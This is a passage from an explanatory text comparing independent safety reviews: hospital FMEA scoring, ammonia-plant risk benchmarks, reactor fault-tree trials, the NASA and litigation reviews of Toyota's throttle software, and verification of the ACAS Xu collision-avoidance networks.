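Some of the differences probably came from the teams' membership. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. But Shebl says it is difficult to explain conclusively why the results differed. That difficulty is a more serious problem for portability than the disagreement itself, because two reviewers can resolve a dispute only if they can find the step where it began. When seven people settle a score by discussion, there is no calculation for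 anyone else to check.

### The risk priority number

A team calculates a failure's risk priority number by scoring its severity, its probability and how hard it would be to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiplying the three scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives an example of two failures with the same number.

| Severity | Probability | Detection | Risk priority number | With one more point of severity |
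|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

An extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 in the first row and 24 in the second. But the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them would be reasonable if they were real quantities, since extra harm matters more when a failure happens often.

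The hospital teams' probability scale shows how much this can distort the result. A score of 5 meant one occurrence every six months, and a score of 9 meant one every three or four days. A failure scored 9 therefore happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, but its score is only 1.8 times as large.

Very different failures can also get the same number. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products, and 24 combinations of scores give 60. One is a rare failure with the worst possible effect (10 × 1 × 6), and another is a constant failure with the mildest effect (1 × 10 × 6).

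Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. If one team scores 5 on all three scales and another scores 7, their products are 125 and 343. When Shebl left out the detection scores, the totals were 1,238 and 2,056, so team 2's total was 1.7 times team 1's instead of 3.2 times. The teams' underlying judgements were therefore closer than their final totals, although the difference was still statistically significant. The aviation assessments described in the previous section avoid part of this problem by using failure rates per hour, which analysts can meaningfully multiply if the failures are independent.

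### Failures that nobody listed

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team 2 found 17 of the 50 failures on team 1's list, or 34%. If it found the same share of all failures, then the 50 on its own list are 34% of the total, which would be about 147. The two lists together contain 83 different failures, so both teams would have missed about 64.

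Software engineers use this calculation, known as capture-recapture, on inspections. Suppose two people inspect the same code separately. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the inspectors have found 25, so about five remain undetected. Fagan's figure of 82% doesn't count undetected defects.

The estimate assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, both inspectors will find the obvious ones, and the estimate will be too low. In the hospital trial, the teams also described failures at different levels of detail, so Shebl may have missed some matches, which would make the estimate too high. The figure of 147 is therefore very rough.

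If two inspectors' findings overlap only slightly, a manager who wants to find as many defects as possible gains a lot by using both. But a small overlap is a problem for a regulator who has only one inspector's report, because another inspector would have written a substantially different one.

In the 2012 study, Shebl and her colleagues checked the hospital lists against incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, and in the remaining two the drug chart specified the wrong route for giving the drug. Neither team had listed omitted doses, even though they were the most commonly reported problem, so agreement between two teams is not evidence that a list is complete.

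The teams also scored most of the failures as likely to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur only about once a year. This is weak evidence against the teams, because staff report few of the things that go wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found in patients' records. But under-reporting does not explain the missing doses, because staff had reported those incidents.

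### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Industrial risk analysts have more data than a hospital team and study better-defined equipment, but their results can still differ greatly. In an early European comparison, recorded in the research database CORDIS, several organisations assessed the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a later comparison, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

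Seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a safety regulator analysed a real ammonia storage site. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, were offered the same site visit and could ask the staff questions.

Some teams searched for hazards by working backwards from an accident, some by working forwards from the failure of individual devices, and others by using checklists. The scenarios they chose differed a lot in detail, but every team identified the most important hazards.

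Estimates of how often these accidents would happen were much less repeatable. Six teams calculated frequencies for 11 agreed scenarios, and their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The organisers then set common values for several inputs that the teams had interpreted differently, such as the length of pipe to consider and the number of truck deliveries, and asked for new estimates.

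| Event | First estimates, per year | Estimates with fixed inputs, per year |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ (20,000-fold) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ (6-fold) |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ (6,800-fold) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (44-fold) |
| A truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ (25,000-fold) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ (14,000-fold) |
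| A truck's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ (150-fold) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ (3,100-fold) |

Most of the disagreement about pipes had come from differences in the inputs. One team, for instance, had assumed that a pipe was in use all year, while another had assumed only 20 hours. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly one or two orders of magnitude, with the loading arm as the exception, but their figures show a wider spread than that. In seven of the 11 scenarios the highest estimate was at most 50 times the lowest, but in the other four it was about 250 to 14,000 times the lowest, and for the truck's tank the spread had grown.

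The loading arm shows why fixed inputs were not enough. One team divided the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found published failure data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which dominated its estimate. Without this team's estimate, the spread would have been 40-fold. But the outlier was not necessarily wrong, because a truck driving away with the arm attached is a plausible accident, and the other teams may have agreed more closely because they left it out.

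Despite these differences, the six teams largely agreed on which events were most and least likely. All of them initially gave the burst truck tank the lowest frequency, or close to it. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong instead of calculating frequencies, so it treated weak and strong barriers alike. It ranked the same event among the most likely because only one or two barriers protected against it.

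The teams also calculated how far a dangerous cloud would spread, meaning one concentrated enough to kill about 1% of people exposed to it for half an hour. For a burst pressurised tank, the distance ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank, it ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because experts did not know how much ammonia would evaporate after landing on water, and the teams assumed anywhere from 8% to 60%.

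Some of the disagreement arose because the teams defined terms differently. For the refrigerated tank, each team calculated the effects of a different accident, because "catastrophic rupture" could mean that the whole tank vanished at once, that the inner tank failed but the concrete wall around it held, or that 40% of the roof broke.

### Agreement by decree

These differences can affect where houses are built. Dutch law forbids houses where the risk of death from a nearby plant exceeds one in a million per year. In ASSURANCE, one team calculated an average radius of 820 metres for that zone and another calculated 1,676 metres, which would keep houses off about four times as much land.

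The Dutch authorities reduced such differences by prescribing the method. In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of tools on an imaginary plant and asked the participants to follow published guidelines. The results were largely within a factor of ten of each other, much closer than in earlier exercises. Every participant still departed from the guidelines somewhere, and the results differed most where the guidance was least developed. According to Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, the Netherlands decided in 2006 to require one detailed method and one software tool.

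This is a sensible way to treat neighbouring landowners alike, but it does not make the answer more accurate. If the guideline contains a failure rate that is ten times too low, every analyst who uses it will get the same wrong result. Checking accuracy requires outside evidence, and some exists for gas clouds. In *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, 21 modelling teams compared their calculations with measurements from real ammonia releases in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can check a tank's failure rate this way if the tank bursts only once in a million years.

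### A digital reactor protection system

Computer systems are more like the machines in the earlier sections than chemical plants are. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which six organisations built fault-tree models of the same simplified reactor protection system. The system had four identical divisions, each with two subsystems. All six organisations used the same description and the same invented failure data.

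Their final results were close. The probability that the system would fail to produce the reactor shutdown signal ranged from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 2.3. The estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core varied by only about 24%. Some models were far more detailed than others, but this made almost no difference to the results.

The first results had been much further apart. Each organisation had decided for itself which identical parts could fail together from a shared cause, and these choices produced what Porthin and colleagues call "extreme variability". The participants then agreed on which parts to group together so that they could study the other differences.

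The result depended heavily on this choice. When the modellers assumed that the two subsystems could never fail from the same cause, the probability of losing the shutdown signal fell roughly a thousandfold, to between 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. The six organisations still agreed fairly well. Separate teams can therefore get similar results under either assumption, but the calculation cannot establish which assumption is true. The calculation for a pair of angle-of-attack sensors had the same weakness. Analysts have long known about the problem. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams studied shared failures in the feedwater system of a German reactor.

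Most of the remaining factor of 2.3 came from how the organisations modelled 16 identical input modules. Two or more of these modules can fail together in 65,519 combinations, too many for the analysis software to handle. Two organisations simplified the model by treating any failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, which made the modules' contribution to the risk about ten times larger than in the other models. The organisations also interpreted the given probability of a software failure differently. Most applied it to each module, but one divided it among the modules.

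Unlike Shebl, the organisers could trace every difference to an assumption, a parameter or a shortcut. The comparison also exposed mistakes, such as misread units, which the modellers corrected. The argument is portable by the standard set out at the beginning, because the reviewers either agreed or could identify the step where they disagreed.

However, the six organisations discussed the system and their early results before producing the final ones, so they were no longer fully independent. Nor were the teams in a more recent comparison of computer programs that calculate the effects of a radioactive release. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that the results depended significantly on how each of six organisations interpreted the task and set up its program. Three rounds of clarification reduced this effect, but a single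 analysis sent to a regulator by one company has not been through such rounds. Dang and colleagues add that five organisations have repeated the protection-system trial on a more realistic design, with the final report due by the end of 2026.

### Hazard analysis with language models

Safety engineers have started to use AI language models for this work. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) examines the limits of such assistance. It cites 2025 studies of whether a model can assess a product's risks or carry out a HAZOP, a method for working out what happens if a flow, pressure or temperature departs from its intended value. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a system for medical devices that links the model's output to evidence, and cites a case study of FMEA in radiation therapy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a model-based analysis that validates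 itself using a form of STPA.

A model can list 50 failures in minutes, so the analysis is now easy to repeat. But two runs of one model are less independent than two separate teams. If its training leads it to overlook omitted doses, it will probably overlook them in every run, at every company that uses it. Agreement between runs could therefore reflect a shared bias. A convincing trial would compare the model's list with those of separate human teams and with reports of real incidents, the two kinds of check that Shebl and her colleagues used.

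### Which steps repeat

The organisers of these trials supplied different amounts of information, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods fairly. The reactor modellers received the design and the failure data, so their trial tested little beyond their modelling. The ammonia teams had to choose their own data, and the hospital teams had to describe the process as well. A hospital procedure is also less well defined than a circuit, since nurses on two wards may do the same task differently. Results from two teams of beginners are weak evidence of how experienced engineers would analyse a brake or a pump.

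Even so, across the trials, separate teams consistently described the system in much the same way and, at the ammonia plant, found the same main hazards. Their calculations usually gave similar results once they had the same inputs and the same assumptions about shared failures. Who was present had much more effect on the detailed list of failures, the severity scores, the choice of failure data and the decision about which parts can fail together.

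Disagreement about a fact is easier to settle than disagreement about a score. Two teams that assume different pipe lengths can measure the pipe, but if one scores the harm from a late dose as 4 and the other as 8, there may be nothing to measure, and averaging the scores would only hide the dispute. A reviewer with limited time should therefore have a second team list the failures without seeing the first list, and ask for the source of every number in the calculation, rather than spend much time repeating the arithmetic.

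## Two reviews of one system: Toyota's electronic throttle

Toyota's electronic throttle had two separate reviews that nobody planned as a comparison. In 2010, NASA engineers studied it for the US government and could not show that it had made any car accelerate by itself. In 2013, experts working for crash victims told an Oklahoma jury that the throttle's software was defective and was a cause of unintended acceleration. Both groups used the source code of the 2005 Camry and agreed on much of what it contained.

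### How the throttle works

The throttle valve controls how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power it produces. In older cars a cable links the valve to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor, starting with the 2002 Camry. The valve can turn through 84 degrees, according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

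Two sensors measure the pedal's position. The second gives a voltage 0.8 volts higher than the first, so the computer can detect a short circuit that puts the same voltage on both wires. The main processor converts the readings into a throttle angle and drives the motor. A second processor, the monitoring chip, can cut the motor's power if it detects a fault, but it does not calculate the throttle angle itself to check the main processor's result.

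The system has several responses to a failure:

- If one pedal sensor fails, the car enters a "limp home" mode that limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle.
- If either sensor shows that the driver has released the pedal, the main processor cuts the fuel whenever the engine exceeds 2,500 revolutions per minute.
- If the motor loses power, springs return the valve to a position slightly above idle.
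- If the computer cannot control the engine safely, it shuts the engine off.

### The complaints

Between 2000 and 2010 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, received 426,911 complaints from vehicle owners. NASA counted 9,698 about unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas, of which 831 were about Camrys. More than half of the events its team reviewed involved a large throttle opening with no known cause, and many drivers said the brakes had not controlled the car. Mechanics typically found no fault afterwards.

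The complaints are weak evidence against the electronics. They increased after publicity, and they did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and some cars had floor mats or sticking pedals that Toyota later recalled.

But Toyota's own testing was also weak evidence in the system's favour. The company reported 35 million miles of system tests from 2005 to 2010. At the rate owners reported, about one event per 1.4 billion miles, those tests would produce 0.025 events on average. Toyota would therefore probably have found nothing even if a software fault had caused every reported event.

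### What the NASA team did

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the main report, reports that the software team worked from April to August 2010 in a Toyota building in California, and later also in a law office that Toyota supported. The team agreed not to take source code or design documents away. Because Toyota supplied the computers, the team encrypted the analysis tools it ran on them. The code comments were in Japanese, so the team relied on interpreters and translation software. It met Toyota's engineers four times a day and sent them more than 100 requests.

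The program had more than 280,000 lines. Three code-checking tools searched it for suspicious patterns, and one flagged 962 places where the program might write past the end of a block of memory. The team reviewed the warnings and found none that could lead to unintended acceleration. In one confirmed mistake, the program wrote 17 bytes to a 16-byte array, but this was harmless. Unlike the Astrée analysis at Airbus, these tools do not prove that errors are absent, and one is designed to omit warnings classed as less relevant.

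The team also used model checking, which explores every possible order of events in a model of the software and can find mistakes that depend on rare timing. Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 10. The first reads 10, but the second interrupts it and changes the counter to 11. The first then resumes and also writes 11, so one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this by blocking interruptions during the calculation.

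The model checker proved that Toyota's method of blocking interruptions was correct. The proof applied only where the code used the method, and the team found variables that several tasks shared without using it. Of the six models, three passed, two revealed possible problems that would occur only with unrealistic delays, and one, which covered how the software learns the pedal's resting position, was inconclusive. Checking that model properly required a realistic simulation of the rest of the car, which could have taken months to build.

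The team used aiT, the tool that Airbus used for its flight software, to bound execution times. Toyota regarded the details of its processor as a trade secret, so the team used the model of a similar chip and allowed for an error of 20%. They had to help the analysis manually for every function in their sample. The bounds were all below 10% of the time available, but aiT analyses one task at a time and could not show that all the tasks together would meet their deadlines.

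To answer that question, the team used measurements from Toyota, which ran the software for an hour at 6,000 revolutions per minute and recorded 880,571 waiting times for tasks with a four-millisecond limit. The team fitted a bell curve to the longest waits and calculated that the chance of exceeding the limit was practically zero. That calculation depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the data. By the rule of three, an hour without a missed deadline shows only that the rate of misses is probably below three an hour, but the team estimated that the relevant Camrys were driven for about a billion hours a year.

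### The stack

The stack is the memory in which a program keeps track of unfinished function calls. If function A needs 100 bytes and calls function B, which needs 60, the program uses 160 bytes of the stack until B finishes. If the calls need more room than the stack has, the program overwrites neighbouring memory.

Toyota used a tool that calculated a maximum stack use of 1,688 bytes, or 41% of the 4,096 available. But according to its manual, the tool could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, and the Camry code contained recursion in three places. Toyota relied on a manual review, the extra space and tests in which the computer had never restarted itself. It assumed that an overflow would corrupt memory and cause bad behaviour, and that the computer would then restart.

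Toyota told NASA's team that recursion could happen at most once on any path through the code. When the team traced one of the three cases, it found that the recursion happened twice, and Toyota's engineers confirmed this. NASA did not analyse the other two cases and described a stack overflow as possible but unconfirmed.

### Tests on cars and parts

The hardware team tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. It exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

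In one pedal from a complaint vehicle, a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor signals. In some conditions, a car with this fault responded jerkily to a slow press of the pedal and could reach full throttle without entering limp-home mode. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, although in theory a second, very specific fault combined with the first could open it without driver input. The team found no sign of that combination in the six cars or in warranty records.

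### From "not found" to "cannot occur"

NASA concluded that the throttle could, in principle, open wide without being detected in two ways. Two precise electrical faults could imitate a pressed pedal, or a software fault in the main processor could open the throttle while the engine otherwise ran normally and the monitoring chip failed to detect it. NASA's engineers found neither in practice, and considered the electronics an unlikely cause of the large openings that drivers had reported. They added that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such software free of errors, and that the absence of proof that the electronics had caused the openings "does not vindicate the system".

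Some public statements were less careful than the report. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted NASA's principal engineer as saying that the study had found "no evidence" of an electronic cause, which was close to what the report said. But Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." A Toyota statement quoted by WardsAuto went further, saying the system was designed and tested to ensure that such acceleration "cannot occur".

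The National Academies note that NHTSA's own report also analysed complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. This evidence could make an electronic cause less likely, but could not prove it impossible.

### The plaintiffs' review

The Oklahoma case concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing the passenger and injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, points out that Toyota's recalls for floor mats and sticking pedals did not cover that model year. The plaintiffs' other software expert was Michael Barr, whose group had inspected the source code.

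According to Dunn in *Toyota's killer firmware*, Barr put stack use at 94%, not counting recursion. That leaves about 246 of the stack's 4,096 bytes. If each recursive call needed 50 bytes, for example, the fifth would overflow the stack. Smerta, in *Toyota's Killer Firmware*, lists what Barr thought Toyota had missed: some calls made through pointers, the memory used by about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and the memory the operating system needs to switch tasks. Toyota also did not monitor the stack while the program was running.

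Barr's main theory was that corrupted memory could make the operating system stop running a task he called "Task X". *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, explains that this task set the throttle angle and ran the cruise control code. If the task stopped with the throttle open, the throttle could stay open while the rest of the engine software kept working.

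In the plaintiffs' vehicle test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour accelerated past 90 with the task no longer running, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In other tests, if the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped running, the acceleration ended only when the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would think of doing in an emergency.

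The experts also criticised how the system protected its memory. The software stored some important values twice, the second time with every bit flipped, so 00000101 was also stored as 11111010. If the second was no longer the exact opposite of the first, the program used a default value. Dunn reports that Toyota did not store all the key data this way, and that the main processor's memory lacked the error-correcting hardware Toyota had claimed. Dunn also reports that Barr called the fail-safe design a "house of cards".

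They also judged the code too complicated. It had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. Koopman testified that he did not need to examine each one to conclude that the software was unsafe.

### Toyota's reply and the verdict

Toyota's lawyer blamed the driver, suggesting that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. The company also had its own software expert, from the consulting firm Exponent.

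In October 2013 the jury found the software defective and held Toyota responsible for the crash, although nobody had shown that a particular software fault caused it. The plaintiffs showed that this kind of acceleration could happen if a software task stopped running, and argued that this was the likely explanation. The jury could accept that argument because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not.

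Such a demonstration may have been impossible. NASA had found that the car could not record its software's state before an event. The car also did not record processor restarts. The evidence was therefore consistent with either a fault that left no trace or a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

In 2016, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine published a critique of Barr's argument about the cause. Its author had reviewed the trial material and thought the argument did not withstand technical scrutiny. The author disclosed that several carmakers had since hired the author's company. This is a reason to check the critique carefully, and Barr's testimony needs the same care because the plaintiffs paid him.

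### Where the reviews differed

| Issue | NASA | Plaintiffs' experts | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack use | 41% by Toyota's calculation, excluding recursion | 94%, with recursion in addition | Recalculating from the code |
| Error-correcting memory | Present | Absent | Examining the chip |
| Global variables | Thousands, which make checking difficult | Thousands, which make the software unsafe | An agreed standard |
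| Effect of a serious software fault | Very likely a restart | A task can die without one | Stopping the task in a test car |
| Cause of reported events | Not found | Death of a task | Records that the car did not keep |

Several of these disagreements are about facts. The two figures for the stack cannot both be correct upper limits, and a third reviewer with the code could check which calls each calculation included. Koopman says NASA apparently relied on wrong information from Toyota about the memory, which inspecting the hardware could have corrected. This mistake matters less for the stack than for random memory errors because, as NASA noted, error-correcting memory does not detect data that the software has wrongly overwritten.

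The two reviews differed over restarts because of an assumption. A watchdog is a timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. According to NASA, the lowest-priority task reset the timer, so the timer would expire if higher-priority tasks took up all the processor's time. But if one of those tasks died, the lowest-priority task would have more time and would keep resetting the timer. This fits Barr's testimony that the watchdog was meant to detect an overloaded processor and could not detect the death of a major task.

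NASA listed a second protection, which was that the processor would restart if it detected an abnormal reply from the operating system. Barr testified that the software threw away the operating system's error codes, which a reviewer could also check by reading the source code.

The fuel cut had a related weakness. It limited the engine separately from the throttle valve, but the main processor controlled both, so one software fault could disable two branches of a fault tree that look independent. NASA acknowledged this and also noted that the software switched off the fuel cut while cruise control was on. Its engineers still considered the system to have several layers of defence, whereas Koopman saw single points of failure.

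Time and access explain other differences between the reviews. Koopman says NASA examined only the main processor, so it had not read the code of the monitoring chip on which its conclusion partly depended. The supplier, Denso, had provided that code, and according to trial testimony Toyota had not checked it either. NASA ended its appendix with a list of unfinished work, including a better timing model, analysis of the remaining recursion and tests of how the car behaves during repeated restarts. The plaintiffs' experts took up some of the same questions.

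The two groups saw much the same code but judged its complexity differently. NASA counted 9,273 global variables in one analysis and 11,528 in another that used a different definition. It estimated that checking them by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said it had done this, and NASA found no problems in a small random sample. NASA also checked the code against 35 rules from MISRA, a set of coding guidelines for cars, and found about 7,100 violations of 14 of them. Nearly all the violations were of three rules about how programmers define and use abbreviations, so the total is a poor measure of danger. NASA concluded that the coding style made faults harder to find, and Koopman considered that enough to reject the software.

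### Who has to prove what

The reviewers were also answering different questions. NHTSA wanted to know whether the electronics could realistically have caused the reported events. NASA's team assumed that a flaw existed and looked for it, so their failure to find one is some evidence that none was there. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw. Suppose an observer initially gives a 20% chance to such a flaw. If the search had a 50% chance of finding it, an empty result lowers the 20% to about 11%. If the search had a 90% chance, the result is about 2%. For some kinds of fault, NASA's search was closer to the first case, because the work on the stack was unfinished and the code in the monitoring chip was unread.

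In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so the unresolved recursion is a gap in Toyota's argument whether or not the stack ever overflowed. An assessor can refuse to accept the 41% figure without producing a crash or even a failing test. A finding of "no cause found" doesn't count as evidence that the parts nobody could analyse are safe.

The same distinction limits the plaintiffs' evidence. Poor structure, missing protection and an inadequate watchdog are good reasons to reject a safety argument, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused one crash, because thousands of other Camrys ran the same software without a reported event. A court has to decide the cause after the harm, while a regulator can demand better evidence before the car goes on sale.

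NASA did not assess whether Toyota's methods of managing hazards met a safety standard, but it recommended that NHTSA consider the controls used in the railway, aerospace, military and medical industries. If the Camry had needed approval under such a system, the developer would clearly have been responsible for resolving the recursion, the unchecked chip and the claim about memory, or for explaining why they did not matter, although this work would have been expensive.

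### Access to the source code

The second review could challenge the first review's claims because the first had recorded details that another expert could check years later, such as a figure of 1,688 bytes, a warning in a tool's manual and a statement about how often a function repeats. A report that said only that Toyota had tested the software for 35 million miles would have contained no comparable details to check.

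But a description of the code does not replace access to it. The public version of the software appendix leaves out some details, such as the number of tasks, and disguises function names in one diagram to protect Toyota's intellectual property. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), an advocacy group, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the government had reached its conclusions. The later review had the same problem. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* reports that reading part of Barr's testimony gave no clear idea of what his group's inspection had found. One group with privileged access could therefore examine the other's argument, but engineers without that access could not judge between the two.

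Outside reviewers still see little of the code in ordinary cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and do not have to publish their software, so a reviewer usually needs the company's permission, a government investigation or a lawsuit to see it. Anyone can buy a car and test it, and a skilled engineer may be able to copy the machine code from its chips, but neither method gives the reviewer the design documents or the reasons for design decisions, such as why 4,096 bytes was considered enough.

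## The same tools applied to a trained network: ACAS Xu

Researchers built 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Unlike Toyota's throttle software, these networks are free for anyone to download. A reviewer can read every number in them and still not learn why a network recommends a left turn, because its behaviour comes from being fitted to data and nobody wrote the rule it follows.

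ACAS Xu is a favourable case for the conventional tools. Its networks are small, each has only five inputs, and engineers had already worked out what the system should do in millions of situations.

### From a table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5° per second), or a strong turn left or right (3° per second). Its designers first used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to give each advisory a score in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the result as a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, the table still held 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million situations, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers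 had only about 120 megabytes available, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds them up. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. This step is called a ReLU.

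One large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network in the prototype that other researchers have analysed has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, and the 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

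Julian and colleagues also compared their networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.472 per 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.451 with the final networks. If every encounter counted equally, those rates correspond to 1,472 and 1,451 near mid-air collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Specification: a table and ten properties

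At Darlington, analysts had to explain every difference between the code and the specification. The ACAS Xu table cannot be a specification in that strict sense, because the networks only approximate it. The large network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the table's points, or about 2.4 million situations. Some differences were improvements. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted the drone seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near-collision.

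*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching.

| Input | Range in property 3 | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 3.4° of straight ahead | Any |
| Intruder's heading | Within 2.4° of directly opposite, on one side | Any |
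| Drone's speed | At least 980 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

For every input in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. This requirement is as exact as a row in a Darlington table, but multiplying the five fractions shows that property 3 applies to only about one part in 40 million of the input range. The properties are therefore far from the completeness that Darlington's tables required, although this fraction is not the probability of such an encounter. Only one of the 45 networks has a property that covers its whole input range.

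A written property can also be wrong. Property 2 required that the networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory when the intruder was distant and much slower than the drone. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory.

### Inspection

A patient reviewer could recompute any advisory by hand from the weights. But no weight corresponds to a requirement, so the reviewer cannot check the network line by line for correctness.

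Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much this matters under ISO 26262, the car safety standard. They counted the recommended methods that would still apply, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. With a specification but no way to interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remained but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs. ACAS Xu is close to this case. With readable code but no specification, about half of each remained.

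People can still inspect the training data. Julian and colleagues found that the table contained an abrupt jump in the score for "clear of conflict", where its designers had added a penalty to stop alerts from ending too early. The networks reproduced the jump badly, which also made their other scores less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards in ordinary code, where an inspector could again read it. Near-collisions in simulation fell from 1.846 to 1.564 per 10,000 encounters.

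### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage is useless for a network, since the program does the same multiplications and additions for every input and a single test runs all of them. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the attempts to fill the gap left by measures such as MC/DC.

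The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A tester who finds a branch that never runs can check it against the requirements, but a neuron that stays at zero has no corresponding requirement. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. If one neuron responds to positive inputs and another to negative ones, the tests 0.5 and −0.5 give full coverage when the activation threshold is low, even if the network gives a wrong output at 0.9.

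Experiments have not shown that tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage, and those with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured particular outputs. In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that the faults credited to high coverage were probably found because researchers had searched for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Such inputs are common almost everywhere in a network's input space. Both studies concerned other networks, mainly image classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about ACAS Xu.

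Because the network has only five inputs, a tester can cover the inputs instead of the neurons. Julian and colleagues compared the large network with the table at all 120 million points. That is far more thorough than most testing, although the network can still make a mistake between points.

### Failure analysis

An FMEA needs parts whose failures have effects an analyst can trace. The computer that runs the network has such parts. For example, a faulty memory chip might change one weight, which engineers can detect by checking the weights against a stored checksum.

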